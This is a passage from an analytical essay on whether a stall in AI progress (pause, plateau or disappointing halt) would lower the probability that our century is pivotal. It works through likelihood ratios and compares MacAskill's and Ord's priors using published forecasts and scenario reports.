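Readers could make a similar mistake with the report that put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 at 20%. That estimate already accounts for the rapid growth in researchers and computing power, so someone who raises it because spending on computing power is soaring counts the same trend twice. She can still raise it for what that computing power has achieved, such as longer time horizons or faster research, because the report left those results out.

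## What remains if AI progress stalls

Suppose the best AI systems stopped improving. We might think that we could drop the factor of 4 for AI progress and leave everything else alone. But a halt is evidence too, and its strength depends on which of three things has happened:

- In a *pause*, the best systems stop improving for a few years, after which progress may resume.
- In a *plateau*, they stop improving for decades or for good, but today's systems keep spreading through the economy.
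- In a *disappointing halt*, they stop improving for just as long, and today's systems turn out to be much less useful than people hoped.

An AI stall is a lasting halt, or near halt, in the growth of what the best AI systems can do. The term covers both a plateau and a disappointing halt but not a pause, although nobody could tell a pause from a stall for the first few years.

### How likely a stall is

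The main official studies don't estimate the probability that AI progress will stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all four as plausible. The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress.

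In the stalled scenario, AI systems in 2030 quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they make unpredictable mistakes and need detailed instructions and checking. The safety report compares this stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Air travel kept growing after that, so the comparison fits a plateau better than a disappointing halt.

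Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and their stalled scenario is already partly out of date. In that scenario, progress levels off soon after 2025, when the best systems had a 50% time horizon of about two and a half hours. METR's estimate for February 2026 was 12 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, has no scenario in which progress stops. In its two slowest scenarios, progress slows after 2028, but the systems of 2030 are still much more capable than those of 2026.

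Shortages of electricity or chips probably won't stop progress before 2030. On current trends, the largest training runs will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts by then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that American power supplies could support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also finds that chip production could allow 100,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which is ten times what current growth requires. It is less certain that investors will keep paying. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as its extra computing power predicted. In one of the British scenarios, a market fall in 2028 bankrupts many start-ups, and AI developers turn from building better models to selling the ones they have.

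Toby Ord, whose prior for the hinge claim is much higher than MacAskill's, has also argued that AI progress will slow. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he said that companies had stopped scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. He found that reinforcement learning mostly helps by letting models think for longer, which costs more every time someone uses them. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026." He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising anyway, because companies can spend more on each attempt. If he is right, progress in other skills could slow before METR's measure, the best known, shows it.

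*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would continue even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. It estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as tripling computing power every year, and that better hardware adds a factor of 1.4. Together they would increase effective computing power tenfold about every 1.6 years. But the safety report gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year for algorithms, and at 2 the tenfold increase would take 2.2 years. Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, so progress on algorithms could slow if spending did.

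The trend in time horizons is the main evidence against a stall. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, assumes that time horizons double every seven months and predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time by 2030. At that rate, METR's figure of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to a working month of about 170 hours by the middle of 2028. METR's staff also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months of their visit. But extrapolating a trend doesn't show when it will end, and Ord's forecast is for a period that has not yet begun.

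Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more of its training until it had better safeguards. These pauses did not amount to a stall, since OpenAI's agents completed about twice as many of its medium-length research tasks on their own in October as in March. Pausing for safety also doesn't suggest that progress is running out, and companies are more likely to do it in a century when AI is dangerous enough to be pivotal.

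### What a stall does to each piece of evidence

On the illustrative figures used so far, people fail to see AI progress like ours in 20% of pivotal fast-technology centuries and 80% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.25 (0.2 / 0.8). A disappointing halt would put us in much the same position as people who never saw such progress. The AI evidence would then divide the odds that our century is pivotal by 4 instead of multiplying them by 4, so the odds would fall 16-fold. Simply removing AI from the list of evidence would lower them only fourfold.

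The ratio of 0.25 for a disappointing halt depends mainly on how many centuries are pivotal for reasons other than AI. If transformative AI arrived in only 60% of pivotal centuries, instead of 90%, the ratio would be 2.8 for AI progress and 0.55 for a disappointing halt. The share of *non-pivotal* centuries with transformative AI mattered most for the ratio of 4, but changing it from 2% to 50% moves the ratio for a disappointing halt only from 0.22 to 0.38.

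A pause is harder to interpret. Every trend that fizzles out first goes flat for a few years, but so do some trends that later recover. If 9% of the trends that lead to transformative AI include a few flat years, progress like ours followed by such years is equally likely whether or not transformative AI is coming (0.88 × 0.09 is about 0.08), and AI has a ratio of 1. If half of them include flat years, AI keeps a ratio of 3. The calculations below use 1, which suits an unexplained pause. After a deliberate pause, the ratio should stay close to 4.

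AI could change society a great deal even if it stopped improving, so a plateau falls between a pause and a disappointing halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that when medical AI matches doctors in research, hospitals often take another three to five years to use it widely. Small and medium-sized firms employ 60% of the world's workers, and many lack the expertise or money to adopt AI. Much of the effect of today's systems would therefore come after they had stopped improving.

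Some of those effects could be harmful. In the Government Office for Science scenario called Open Frontier, progress slows but freely available models catch up with the best ones, and criminals and hostile states improve their attacks faster than others improve their defences. Access could also become less equal. Ord told 80,000 Hours that people could no longer all use the same AI, because companies had begun to charge much more for models that think longer. A ratio of 0.5 for a plateau is a rough compromise.

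If AI progress stalls, biotechnology keeps at least the ratio of 1.5 that it has without AI, because cheap DNA synthesis and the warnings about mirror bacteria do not depend on further advances in AI. The ratio should be slightly higher, because programs that design viruses already exist and would remain.

Growth would still be evidence that our era is rare, because growth of 2% or 3% a year is too fast to last whether or not AI improves. A stall could even make the era rarer. If a shrinking population ended fast growth after five centuries instead of 100, MacAskill's 10% would be shared among five centuries, giving each a 1 in 50 chance of being the most influential instead of 1 in 1,000. But people would also make fewer inventions in so short an era, so the 10% should fall. If it fell to 1%, each century's chance would be 1 in 500. These calculations keep the ratio of 90.

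If AI progress stalls, the forecast that growth will accelerate again loses its most plausible mechanism. Each decade of steady growth would also make the hyperbolic curve fit worse. On the two less favourable views of the long growth record, the record's ratio after a disappointing halt would be between 0.8 and 1.3, which is close enough to 1 that the calculations leave it out.

### The results with and without AI progress

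The table gives the probability that our time is pivotal in each case. The columns for MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 include the ratio of 90 for fast growth. The columns for Ord's prior of 1 in 20 leave it out because that prior already takes fast growth into account. "Separate" means we treat AI and biotechnology as different routes to a pivotal century and average their ratios.

| What happens to AI | Ratios for AI and biotechnology | MacAskill's prior, multiplied | MacAskill's prior, separate | Ord's prior, multiplied | Ord's prior, separate |
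|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | 4 and 2 | 0.7% | 0.27% | 30% | 14% |
| Pause | 1 and 1.5 | 0.13% | 0.11% | 7% | 6% |
| Plateau | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 4% | 5% |
| Disappointing halt | 0.25 and 1.5 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 2% | 4% |

After a disappointing halt, someone who began with Ord's prior ends up below their initial 5%, because the evidence from AI now counts against a hinge more strongly than the remaining evidence from biotechnology counts for it. Someone who began with MacAskill's prior ends up at least 30 times above it, almost entirely because of fast growth. Starting from Ord's figure of 1 in 2,000 and multiplying by 90 for fast growth again leaves a probability of about 2% after a disappointing halt, so the two don't disagree about growth.

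If AI progress continues, treating the developments as separate routes to a pivotal century gives a lower probability of one than multiplying the evidence from each. If AI progress stalls, treating them as separate gives the higher probability, because bad news about AI doesn't change the chance of a pivotal century through biotechnology. When we multiply, the same news lowers the probability of every kind of pivotal century.

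It would be a mistake to reduce the 30% in the top row because AI progress might stall, since the ratio of 4 already accounts for trends that come to nothing. On the figures behind that ratio, someone who starts from Ord's prior and multiplies by that ratio should give about a 24% chance that transformative AI won't arrive this century despite progress like ours. Her probability that our time is pivotal would fall to about 1% if she learned that it wouldn't arrive and rise to 39% if she learned that it would. Weighted by 24% and 76%, these average to the 30% she started with. If she thinks progress like ours leads to nothing more often, she should change the ratio instead. If that happens in 25% of centuries rather than 8%, AI's ratio falls from 4 to 2.4.

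### What people argued before today's AI

We can compare these results with estimates from 2019 and 2020, before anyone had measured time horizons or research speed. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill gives five general reasons that brought him to a probability of between 0.1% and 1% that we are. Only one of them, the forecast of a coming peak in growth, depends on AI. A commenter on the post estimated a 2% chance that the most pivotal moment falls in the next ten centuries, an average of about 0.2% per century.

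After a pause, the probability from MacAskill's prior is 0.11% or 0.13%, near the bottom of his range. We should expect this, because a ratio of 1 describes someone who can't yet tell whether AI will transform society, which was roughly his position in 2019. A disappointing halt takes the probability below his range, since we would then know something about AI that he didn't. The agreement between the pause figures and his range is only weak support for the calculation, because the calculation starts from his prior.

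MacAskill had the impression that many longtermists he knew were much more confident and would give the hinge hypothesis more than 30%. Although they reached this view before most of the progress described here, a stall could still weaken it, because one of the two stories behind it, lock-in, was already mainly about AI. Someone who was at 30% in 2019 should rise to 63% if AI progress has a likelihood ratio of 4, and fall to about 10% after a disappointing halt.

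On Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), the risk of existential catastrophe this century would fall from one in six to about one in 15 if a stall removed all the risk from AI. That would still be very high by historical standards. MacAskill puts the risk of an asteroid collision at about one in a million per century, and thinks that even a collision would probably not kill everyone.

The time of perils story could therefore still hold without AI, in a weaker form. Suppose all this risk is risk of extinction, and that it drops to 0.1% per century after this one. Removing a risk of one in six would add about 167 centuries to humanity's expected future, and removing one in 15 would add about 67. If the risk of one in 15 lasted for ten centuries instead of one, removing it for our century alone would add only about 36. People living in the last of those ten centuries could add about 67,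 so they would be better placed than we are.

Subtracting AI's share is also a rough method, because a stall would not make existing systems safe, and some of the remaining risk may depend on AI, as biological risk does. Ord's estimates are his own judgements. He has since concluded that slower scaling will probably delay powerful AI, which would move some of the danger past 2100 without removing it.

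### Taking away biotechnology or growth instead

If AI kept improving but vaccines, early detection and the screening of DNA orders ended the biological danger for good within ten years, biotechnology would have a ratio of 1 for the rest of the century. The probability would be 0.36% instead of 0.7% from MacAskill's prior, and 17% instead of 30% from Ord's. Losing biotechnology as evidence halves the odds, whereas a disappointing halt in AI divides them by 21. If AI and biotechnology support separate routes, the odds fall by a sixth without biotechnology and by about 70% after a disappointing halt.

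People who ended the biological danger for good would have ended part of the time of perils. It would be odd to deny that their decade was pivotal, so the lower figures apply to the people who come after them.

If the world economy kept growing at about 3% a year for decades while AI systems kept getting better at every test, the ratio of 90 for fast growth would not change, but the long growth record would lose its small ratio of 1.1. The ratio for AI progress would change more, because we would have learned that AI systems can improve for decades without transforming the economy. If progress like ours appeared in 40% of the centuries without transformative AI, instead of 8%, that ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.8. The probability would then be about 0.3% starting from MacAskill's prior and 16% starting from Ord's.

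It would take decades of steady growth to show that AI will not speed up the economy, because businesses were slow to reorganise around earlier technologies too. Steady growth would be weaker evidence against lock-in than against the growth forecasts. An AI system could make one government or company impossible to remove and still have little effect on growth, just as nuclear weapons gave a few governments the power to kill a large part of humanity without speeding up the world economy.

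### Less pivotal, or pivotal later

A stall could mean that no decisive event is coming, or that it will come later. Shulman's view that the chance of lock-in depends more on technology than on dates suggests a delay. The lock-in argument does not require the event to happen in any particular century. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quotes C. S. Lewis, who imagined a single age that gains power over all later ones and placed it, for the sake of argument, in the hundredth century.

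The Government Office for Science expects that after a slowdown, AI developers would keep looking for new designs, and a sudden breakthrough could then surprise institutions. Slower progress gives people more time to prepare, but they may not use it if they have decided that AI was overrated.

If a stall only postpones the decisive event, it barely weakens Parfit's claim, which was about the next few centuries. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the most influential century is one of ten fast-growth centuries, so that each has a 5% chance. If a stall ruled out our century, the chance for each of the other nine would rise to 5.3%, and the total for all ten would fall only to 47%. But the claim that people alive *now* are among the most influential would lose almost all its support.

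MacAskill suggests other times that could be pivotal. A final world war might leave a single global culture, or a world government might adopt a constitution that lasts. The settlement of other solar systems might begin with an auction of land there. If the land paid off only after a very long time, most bidders would not want it, and the few who cared about the distant future could buy it cheaply, much as the United States bought the Louisiana territory, now 23% of the country, for $15 million.

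Shulman replied that far more people will be alive by then. If lock-in is about as likely in two periods but the later one has a billion times as many people, each person in the later period has far less influence over it. Earlier events may also have already settled the outcome. People at a postponed hinge may therefore each have less influence than we would have had. This matters more for MacAskill's definition than for present pivotality.

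A postponed hinge may be a reason for donors to save. In one of MacAskill's examples, we have a 60% chance of using a sum of money well and our successors have an 80% chance, so we should pass the money on. Savings may also grow faster than the economy. If they grow one percentage point a year faster, their share of the world's wealth will be seven times as large after 200 years. A commenter on his forum post objected that he knew of no reliable way to pass resources to future centuries. A stall might also reduce the return on savings, since much of today's investment depends on AI.

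Shulman's argument about diminishing returns suggests spending some money now and some later. If returns to spending within a period diminish in the way economists usually assume, a period with ten times the influence should get ten times the spending. If a stall in AI progress cut the influence of our time to a fifth, the best rate of spending now would also fall to a fifth.

A pause could be a reason to spend more on AI safety, because the decisive event might still be near and there would be more time to influence it. In the British scenario where a market fall follows the slowdown, investment cuts also hold back safety research, so each extra dollar might achieve more than it does now.

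After a disappointing halt, the case for spending on AI would be much weaker. But MacAskill thought it plausible that people should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hinge hypothesis were true, even if its probability were only 0.1%. After such a halt, the probability is slightly below 0.1% on his prior and at least 20 times higher on Ord's.
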